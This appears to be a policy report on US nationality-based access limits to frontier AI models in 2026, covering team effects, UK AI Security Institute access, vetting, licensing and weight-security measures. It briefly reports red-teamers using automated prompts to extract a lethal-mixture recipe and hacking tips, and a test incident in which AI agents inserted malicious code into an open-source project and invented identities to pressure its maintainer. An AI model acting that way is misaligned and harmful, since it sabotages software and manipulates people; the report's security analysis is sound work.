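Someone can support restrictions while accepting that they drive some researchers away, because a stolen frontier model might be worth more to a hostile government than those researchers are to the United States. Whether restrictions are worthwhile depends on how much theft they prevent and on the size of both losses.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ban makes a lab lose 50 researchers, each worth $20 million a year to it, and that the theft of its best model would cost $20 billion. The ban then costs the lab $1 billion a year, which is 5 percent of $20 billion, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 5 percentage points. Cutting the chance from 20 percent to 14 percent would be enough. If the chance was only 3 percent to begin with, even a ban that prevented every theft would cost more than it saved.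 A theft that helped someone build a biological weapon, however, could do far more than $20 billion in damage.

The sum also leaves out what the 50 researchers do next. If 10 of them join Chinese companies, a ban meant to keep technology from reaching China would send some of it there, because they would bring years of experience, including knowledge of which methods failed.

Oschinski and colleagues share the same concern about China but recommend the opposite policy. They propose that the Defense Department identify valuable researchers at Chinese AI labs and recruit them, as the United States recruited German rocket scientists after the Second World War. A nationality limit would keep those same researchers away from the best models, so the government would have to choose between the two policies.

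## What happens to collaboration when access depends on nationality?

A researcher who keeps her job but loses access to her lab's best model can still write code and attend meetings. But she can't check her colleagues' work on that model, so they lose whatever she would have noticed. Anthropic has not described how its teams coped during the 18 days of the June order, so the effects within a team must be inferred from what the jobs involve.

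### One training run

In a hypothetical case, ten people train a new model over three months. Every few hours, the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights at that moment. Three of the ten are foreign persons, including Anna, the Canadian engineer from earlier. Halfway through, the government bars foreign persons from accessing the model, and the lab's lawyers decide that the ban covers checkpoints.

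That night the model's error rate jumps. The cause could be a faulty chip, a bad batch of data or a mistake in the code. To find out, an engineer loads the last good checkpoint, changes one thing and runs the next few hundred steps again. Anna can suggest a cause, but she can't test it. If she wrote the failing code, someone else has to learn how it works while the chips sit idle.

Evaluation is easier to divide. Anna can write the test questions, and an American colleague can run them and send her the scores. This stops working when a score looks wrong, because somebody then has to read the model's answers to see whether the model failed or the question was badly worded.

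Red-teaming, or attacking a model's safeguards to find weaknesses, is much harder through a colleague because each attempt depends on the last reply. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers at the UK's AI Security Institute using a custom algorithm to send a model thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for a lethal mixture. They got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

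Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to work out how it produces its answers. They need the weights, or a tool that shows the model's internal activity, so even a narrow access rule could stop them. They could work on a model whose weights are public, but the results might not hold for the lab's own model.

| Task | If the rule covers only weights | If the rule covers all use |
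|---|---|---|
| Debugging a training run | Mostly stops | Stops |
| Evaluation | Continues | She can design tests but not run them |
| Red-teaming | Mostly continues | Stops |
| Interpretability | Mostly stops | Stops |

Losing 30 percent of its members affects far more than 30 percent of the team's work. If a problem needs three of the ten people, chosen at random, the chance that all three still have access is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8, or about 29 percent. Roughly seven in ten such problems would involve someone who can't look at the model. A lab could lower that number by retraining people and reorganizing the team, but not in 18 days.

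A rule like this also affects people who don't work on the model. In June, Greenberg Traurig told employers to check whether coding tools used by their international staff could call Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and to be ready to block or reroute them. Two programmers on the same project could end up with different coding assistants. In SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, Mayur Upadhyaya, who runs the software company APIContext, said that restricting access by nationality "sounds straightforward, but global organisations don't operate that way".

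### Offices in London, Zurich and Toronto

A foreign-person rule removes some members of a team in San Francisco, but nearly all members of a team in London. If the rule also covers exports to every destination, as the June letter did, it removes the Americans in London too, because giving them the model there means exporting it to Britain.

Ordinary deemed-export rules are less strict, but the company still has to know each person's citizenship and residency before scheduling a video call about controlled code with staff in Zurich or Toronto. An office that couldn't get licenses could still work on older models, but its staff would gradually fall behind their American colleagues.

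Restrictions like these would be especially awkward for Google DeepMind, because its headquarters are in London and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is British. If Google had received a letter like Anthropic's, it would have needed a license before Hassabis could use his company's strongest model, unless he has a green card. Researchers in California could have kept working on the model but could not have sent it to headquarters.

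The rule might also encourage Google to move work out of the United States. The EAR cover technology that is in the United States or came from there, along with some foreign technology that depends on American parts or know-how. A training method that a British team invents and keeps in London may fall outside them. If the team copies the method to a server in Oregon, it becomes subject to the EAR, and sending it back to London could require a license, so a cautious manager would keep it there from the start. Commerce could close part of this gap, since its 2025 AI Diffusion Rule was written to cover some model weights trained abroad on advanced American chips. There is no sign that Google has received such a letter or moved any research because of one.

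### Britain's request for an exemption

The British government spent the weekend after the June 12 letter asking the White House to restore British access. Prime Minister Keir Starmer wanted a "carve-out" for British nationals and companies, according to Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026), a repost of a New York Post story. A Trump administration official told the Post that exempting any country, even a close ally, would be "completely illogical".

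The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that a source close to Trump had already told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. The sources for these refusals are all unnamed, but their accounts match each other and what happened next.

City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that the order was meant to make Anthropic withdraw the models completely while officials assessed them, not to single out Britain or Europe. An exemption for Britain would have worked against that aim. Officials expected to lift the restrictions for everyone or for no one, and on June 30 they lifted them for everyone.

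Starmer was due to meet Trump that week at the G7 summit in Évian, France, but it isn't clear whether he raised the request in person. At the opening dinner on Monday, June 15, other leaders instead discussed access for "trusted partners", which could have been countries or companies, mainly with Lutnick, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). On Wednesday, President Emmanuel Macron of France led talks on the same idea with the other leaders and the heads of several AI companies, Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported.

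The summit produced no agreement. Nine days later Lutnick approved a list of trusted partners for Mythos 5, but he chose American agencies and companies, not allied governments.

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, blamed no one for the shutdown but said that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" and fail to diversify (Fortune, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, similarly called for more "sovereign AI capability", meaning AI that another government can't switch off (Ingham, 2026, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*).

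### Did the UK AI Security Institute keep its access?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before release. Developers cooperate voluntarily. A minister told the House of Lords on June 16 that AISI had access to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). One peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards before the launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister did not dispute this when replying.

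It is not publicly known whether AISI could still use the models between June 12 and June 30. The letter made no known exception for AISI, and Anthropic would have needed a license to give it access. The minister told the Lords that the models were unavailable worldwide but did not say whether that included AISI. The government said in January that it gives no "running commentary" on which models AISI is testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so this may remain unknown.

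AISI certainly had access to Mythos 5 again by late July. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that, during AISI's tests, AI agents running on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. US officials had as much reason as British officials to want that finding.

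Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to AISI first, although comparable American organizations had access, according to a Financial Times report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was reportedly the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra around the same time, so this still looked like one company's decision.

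Later that month, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems first, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model.

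The White House dropped the request in October after lobbying by Narayan, according to a Telegraph report summarized in Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) adds that American developers can again give AISI early access without defying the administration.

The September request limited an organization's access because of its country, regardless of its staff's nationalities. Xander Davies, the American head of AISI's red team, would have lost early access along with his British colleagues, while a British engineer at OpenAI in San Francisco would have kept hers. The result is still bad for joint safety work. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart,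 according to The Next Web.

### Allied security teams and the RUSI analysis

SC Media UK reports that many British security specialists found the American worries about hacking understandable but were more troubled that a tool could disappear overnight. Some now want companies to plan for losing an AI model as they would for losing a cloud provider. The article also says that Fable 5 came back after Anthropic introduced a "nationality-verification regime". This is probably a mistake, because Anthropic's own account of the return mentions a new classifier but no nationality checks.

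Some reports exaggerate the immediate damage. The Next Web wrote that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers suddenly lost a tool they had built into their work. But Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and few hospitals buy, test and come to depend on software that quickly. Two American firms, Cisco and Dragos, also still had an older version, Mythos Preview, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*.

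The slower effects were more serious. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and it still had no access to Mythos 5.1. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in early July that the administration was keeping allies from the strongest models even though the export controls had ended. During those months, listed American companies could use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their software, while a German company running similar software might have had to wait for someone else to find the flaws in its own.

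Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, sees the June order as part of a larger change. In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, she argues that governments and labs increasingly treat access to AI as a national-security matter, which lets a few people decide it in private. She expects three results:

- Access becomes fragmented, because each lab and government sets its own terms. Independent testers suffer most, since they need more access as models improve and nobody has agreed how much is enough.
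- Countries outside the United States feel excluded, so they build their own models or adopt Chinese ones with public weights. Singapore's national program already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.
- Labs become easier for a government to control, because each one negotiates alone.

Hurel accepts that some models need tiered access, and she contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Act, a published law that sets out when officials may demand to evaluate a model. Her third point is persuasive, because Anthropic did negotiate alone in June. Her second is harder to judge, because Singapore chose Qwen before the order, and a country may prefer a free model for reasons unrelated to Washington. She writes mainly about governments, testers and security teams, and says little about a lab's own foreign staff.

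### What happened to joint research after 2018

No one has measured how the June order affected collaboration. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, began investigating whether scientists were hiding foreign ties, mostly to China.

In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and two colleagues examined the publications of more than 100,000 US scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues elsewhere abroad. After the investigations began, the scientists with colleagues in China became less productive relative to the others. The gap was clearer when the researchers accounted for the papers' impact, and larger in fields that had received more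 NIH money or collaborated more with China.

The comparison group accounts for anything that made all international work harder, but not for problems specific to China, such as its long border closure. The investigations may therefore have caused only part of the fall.

Flynn, Glennon and their colleagues found that fewer Chinese students were coming to American universities. In the same study, anti-Chinese sentiment appeared to reduce the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States by 2 to 6 percent. Researchers in China also began citing American work much less, while Americans cited Chinese work about as often as before.

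Joint research between the United States and China is a small part of all AI research but had not collapsed by 2025. WIRED counted papers at that year's NeurIPS conference and found that about 3 percent had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, roughly the same share as in 2024. WIRED classified authors by employer rather than nationality. If a Chinese citizen at Google writes a paper with an American colleague, it isn't counted as a joint US–China paper, so the figures would not fall if Google stopped them from working together.

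### The case for less collaboration

Some joint work is risky. A red-team report explains how to defeat a model's safeguards, and each additional reader could leak it. Sharing weights with a partner abroad gives hackers a second network to attack. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. Labs should hesitate to share weights if they can't protect their own copy.

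The White House also has a reasonable case for getting access first. If a new model can break into government systems, officials will want to repair those systems before more people have it, and a short delay sets AISI back much less than permanent exclusion would. But AISI's testers sometimes find the weaknesses that need repairing, and they can't look for them during a delay.

Supporters of restrictions can also point out that frontier labs are already secretive. They publish little about how they train their best models, and OpenAI keeps many of its employees out of one another's projects. A Canadian who can't see a model may have many American colleagues who can't see it either. Because of this secrecy, the studies of university scientists, which count papers and citations, are a poor guide to what a lab would lose.

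Secrecy makes exclusion worse for the person excluded, though. A university scientist who loses a Chinese co-author can still read that co-author's next paper. If Anna loses access to her lab's model, her colleagues probably won't publish what they learn, and they may need a license to tell her.

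## How can a lab protect its models without excluding foreigners?

A lab can let most of its foreign employees keep working normally if it identifies the few tasks that would let someone steal a model or extract dangerous information from it, and closely supervises whoever does them. Aerospace firms, chipmakers and universities have handled export-controlled technology this way for decades, using technology control plans. Just Security argues that every frontier lab with foreign employees who might see controlled information should have one.

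### What goes into a technology control plan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks for six elements in a plan: commitment from management, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A frontier lab could put them into practice in this order:

1. List what is sensitive. The list would include the weights of the newest models, the code that trains them, unpublished training methods, and evaluations that try to draw out weapons instructions. The lab also has to work out which of these the export rules control, because a trade secret may need protection without needing a license.
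2. Sort jobs by the harm someone could do in them, whatever passport that person holds.
3. Vet people in proportion to that harm.
4. Restrict access and log it. At an aircraft company, a log shows who opened which drawing. An AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a file, so Just Security recommends recording both what employees ask internal models and what the models answer.
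5. Train staff. Anna's colleagues need to know that explaining a controlled method to her over lunch may be an export, even if she never sees a document.
6. Audit the plan. The lab can check whether people who changed jobs lost their old access, and whether employees' questions to internal models match their work.

Evaluation logs need protection too. If, during an evaluation, a model explains how to make a nerve agent, the log will contain the explanation, so the lab should let very few people read that log.

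### How closely to check each person

The US government already grades its jobs by the harm an employee could cause. People in "public trust" positions don't see classified information, but according to the research organization RAND, agencies still assess whether they are suitable, because poor judgment in those jobs could damage government operations.

Just Security proposes three levels of employee screening for labs. For most employees, the lab would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government lists of restricted people. It would also review the foreign contacts of anyone who queries unreleased models or runs evaluations involving cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and face continuing checks.

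The middle level borrows the "substantive contacts" test from ITAR, the US arms-export rules. The test covers travel to a restricted country, contact with its nationals, business relationships, a home there, and a salary or other regular payments from there, according to *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* in eCFR, the government's online text.

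The State Department wrote this test in 2011 for foreign companies that receive American defense technology. Earlier rules had effectively made those companies collect their employees' nationalities and countries of birth, which conflicted with some foreign human rights laws, according to Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011). The exemption, section 126.18, covers only foreign employers, so a lab in San Francisco can't use it to avoid a license, but it can ask the same questions.

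Those questions can identify people whom a nationality rule would miss, such as an American engineer who earns consulting fees from a company in Shanghai. They can also flag far too many people, because almost everyone in a lab with 100 Chinese employees has continuing contact with a Chinese national. *Frequently Asked Questions* from DDTC, the State Department office that runs the arms-export rules, calls the test "a discretionary standard" and tells companies to try to settle doubtful cases themselves. A lab would need to write down which contacts count, or each manager will decide differently. It could perhaps include payments and official ties but not ordinary friendships.

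The security-clearance guidelines that Just Security would adapt for the most sensitive jobs come from Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4). The 13 guidelines include foreign influence and foreign preference, as well as debts, drug use, criminal conduct and careless handling of secrets. Having relatives abroad doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. Officials consider which country the relatives live in, what they do, and how strong the applicant's ties to the United States are.

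The guideline on foreign preference would work badly at a lab, because the government wrote it for applicants who are nearly all US citizens. An American who acquires a second citizenship may have to explain why, but a Chinese engineer shows no preference by holding a Chinese passport. A lab that copied the guideline unchanged could exclude people solely because they are foreign citizens.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security engineers from frontier labs, has drafted a stricter scheme. SL5 stands for "Security Level 5", protection that could plausibly stop the most capable governments' top-priority operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

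Under the draft, a lab assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels based on the job's access to protected models and critical systems. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire. Starting at level 3, employees report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At level 4, they also give notice of travel, and the lab interviews them and their references. Custodians of the model weights are at level 5 and accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The lab repeats its screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

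The draft bases these levels on access, not citizenship. However, a passage it takes from a general federal standard lists citizenship and nationality among possible criteria for screening outside developers. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but they may not endorse all of it, and their companies may not follow it.

### An example with 1,000 employees

The lab in the earlier example about theft had 1,000 employees, of whom 250 were foreign persons, including 100 Chinese citizens. Suppose it uses Just Security's three levels, with people of each status spread evenly across them. All the numbers are invented.

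| Work | Check | Chinese citizens without green cards | Other foreign persons | Green-card holders and US citizens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and restricted-party lists | 70 | 105 | 525 | 700 |
| Unreleased models or dangerous evaluations | The same, plus a review of foreign contacts | 28 | 42 | 210 | 280 |
| Able to move weights or disable safeguards | Full investigation | 2 | 3 | 15 | 20 |

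If the three checks take 1, 10 and 60 hours per person, the lab needs 700 + 2,800 + 1,200 = 4,700 hours, or a year's work for two to three investigators. Fully investigating everyone would take 60,000 hours and more than 30 investigators, who would spend nearly all their time on people who can't access the weights.

The number of employees who need a license depends mainly on what the Commerce Department decides to control. Suppose the 20 people at the top level and 40 from the middle one handle the model's source code or weights. Six of these 60 are Chinese citizens without green cards, and nine are other foreign persons.

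| Rule | Employees who need a license |
|---|---|
| No published control on models or weights, as in early December 2026 | 0 |
| License to release source code or weights to Chinese citizens | 6 |
| License to release source code or weights to any foreign person | 15 |
| License for any foreign person to use the model, as in the June letter | 250 |

The first row leaves out cases where a model's answer is itself controlled technology, such as the design of a listed part. The last row assumes everyone at the lab uses the model.

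Just Security expects a good plan to limit licensing to a small set of roles. That works under the second and third rules, because the lab can reduce the number of people who handle code and weights. Under a rule like the June letter, even with the best plan, the lab would have to write 250 license applications or cut off 250 people.

### Applying for a license

If Wei, the Chinese engineer, moves from London to San Francisco while the second rule is in force, his employer has to apply for a license just for him. Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), the application should include his résumé, passport, visa and work permit, a letter of explanation and the lab's technology control plan.

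The letter has to identify the technology by its number on the control list and describe where Wei will see it and what he will do with it. BIS warns that "for research purposes" is not enough. The lab must also explain what it expects to gain from his work. His résumé has to cover his degrees, jobs, publications and any military service, including his rank, and account for every gap. If he has family or property in the United States, the lab should mention it.

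BIS's general policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorized people or uses, and if the employer accepts the license conditions. Wei would certify in writing that he understands the terms. The lab would report on his job and immigration status every year, and the license would be valid only while his visa and work permit were.

The licensing process suits a factory better than an AI lab. A company can easily describe the work of an engineer who will run one production line for three years. But Wei might debug a training run in March and help invent a new training method in May, and a license written for debugging may not cover the new research.

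Chinese nationals have the hardest time. Some license exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive controlled technology, but Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers China. Wei would also face a presumption of denial if Commerce used the military-intelligence rule again. The ITAR policy on Chinese nationals could still keep him out of some weapons evaluations, even if he did well in vetting.

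With a green card, Wei would no longer need a license. But the United States limits how many green cards it gives each year to people born in any one country, and applicants born in China often wait much longer than those born in Canada.

### What the law allows an employer to do

A lab usually can't legally avoid these restrictions by hiring only US citizens. Section 1324b of title 8 of the U.S. Code bars most employers from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire, fire or recruit. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most green-card holders. Employers may make an exception if another law, a regulation or a government contract requires it, but the export rules rarely do, because they control access to technology rather than hiring.

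The Justice Department has penalized employers that read the export rules too broadly. In 2019, Honda Aircraft agreed to pay about $44,600 over job advertisements that restricted applicants by citizenship status. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the department found that it had required green-card holders to show foreign passports as part of its export checks. The department published guidance that year advising employers to keep export checks separate from the form that confirms a new employee may work in the United States. It also acts against employers for favoring visa workers, and OpenAI reached a settlement over this in August.

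Section 1324b gives Julien, the French engineer with a green card, much more protection than it gives Anna or Wei. A lab can't turn Julien away for lacking US citizenship. But that ban doesn't cover people on temporary work visas, so a lab could probably reject Anna or Wei because they might need a license. If it hired Anna and refused Wei simply because he was Chinese, he might have a claim for national-origin discrimination under other civil-rights laws. The lab could reply that export rules treat China and Canada differently, which would be a better defense if Wei's job involved controlled technology.

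California's law on background reports, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, is another obstacle. Just Security proposes that Congress override this kind of procedural rule for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. But if candidates could no longer request a copy of the report, mistakes would be harder to correct. This matters for someone like Wei, who may share his name with thousands of people.

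### What the government has promised

Federal agencies could make vetting much more useful because they have intelligence files that companies can't see. President Trump promised some help in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which he signed on June 5, 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

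The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. That period ended on October 3. The memorandum says the partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with measures such as sharing threat intelligence and testing models together. The agencies could therefore comply without helping to vet anyone, and a lab that wanted the help would have no legal right to it.

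There is no public evidence that any lab has received vetting help under the memorandum. On December 8, the NSA said it was working with AI companies because foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The statement doesn't mention vetting. Agencies could be vetting employees quietly, since neither they nor the labs have much reason to publicize it.

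Just Security suggests that the government keep any secret information to itself and send the lab only a recommendation about access. This would avoid showing a report to a suspected spy. But a researcher who lost her job on secret grounds couldn't contest them, and few managers would dare to overrule the recommendation.

According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), the NSA may require government security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. This would be much closer to a nationality limit, since clearances go almost only to citizens. It would exclude Julien as well as Anna and Wei. The NSA denied that it was slowing technology down, but its statement, as reported, did not address the clearance proposal.

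### What vetting can miss or get wrong

Vetting mostly covers a person's past, so it can miss later coercion. Even under the SL5 draft's strictest schedule, an employee might go 13 months between reviews unless monitoring detects something unusual. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is "inherently limited" and that labs may need government help to reach the security they describe.

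Vetting can also turn into ethnic profiling, even if everyone takes the same test. Suppose 90 percent of the 28 Chinese citizens at the invented lab's middle level have close family or money in a restricted country, as do 10 percent of the other 252 people. The test flags about 25 people from each group, although Chinese citizens are a tenth of the total. If the reviewer then clears 20 of the 25 others but only 5 of the 25 Chinese citizens with similar ties, nationality is determining the result. A lab that recorded the reasons for each decision could find this pattern in an audit, but the people it turned down would have little chance of finding it.

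Automated checks could make this worse. Marine Corps Times reports that some academics fear AI tools for vetting researchers will lead to a repeat of the China Initiative, because the tools can get the dates and nature of a research partnership wrong. David Cattler, who until September led the agency that screens people for US clearances, called automated tools "extremely useful" for finding patterns in large amounts of data, but said they should support human analysts, who can judge context and intent.

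A mistaken refusal may also send knowledge abroad. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues that researchers who lose federal grants over their affiliations still have their ideas and now have a reason to seek funding elsewhere. The same could happen with an engineer whom a lab bars from its model weights.

Vetting can also be too slow for AI research. If a lab trains a model in three months and Wei's license takes two, he misses most of the run. The SL5 draft allows provisional access during vetting if the lab adds other safeguards, but a lab can't grant that access where the law requires a license first. The lab can apply early if it knows months ahead which technology Wei will need.

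### Safeguards that apply to everyone

Requiring two people to approve any operation on the weights protects against coercion better than an interview does. If Wei can't copy the weights alone, threatening his parents is much less useful, and he can truthfully say so. Thiergart and colleagues require at least one of the two to be a level 5 custodian and don't allow anyone to be alone in the rooms where employees can reach the protected systems.

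The two people could still conspire. If two of the lab's 20 custodians are thieves, they make up only one of the 190 possible pairs, so random assignment will rarely put them together. If custodians choose their own partners, the thieves can choose each other. The federal standard that the SL5 draft builds on suggests rotating the duty to reduce this risk. Over several hundred shifts, even random pairing would probably bring the thieves together, so the lab needs other protections.

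One of these is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which the SL5 draft calls for. A thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy 2 terabytes of weights in less than half an hour. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 185 days. The limit doesn't depend on anyone's honesty or nationality, and it would slow a hacker abroad as much as an employee at the lab. People would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives.

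These safeguards also make work harder for everyone. The draft bans interactive coding on the systems that hold the weights, and the lab must test and approve each program before it runs there. An interpretability researcher who wants to try ten small changes in a day would spend much of it waiting. According to the draft, training one model across several distant sites might also become infeasible. The task force wants labs to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, but labs could adopt two-person approval much sooner.

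Limits on copying do less to protect training methods because, as RAND points out, these can leak through a conversation or a screen someone else can see. Information tents like OpenAI's reduce the risk, but the researchers who develop a method still have to know it, so the lab has to rely more on vetting them.
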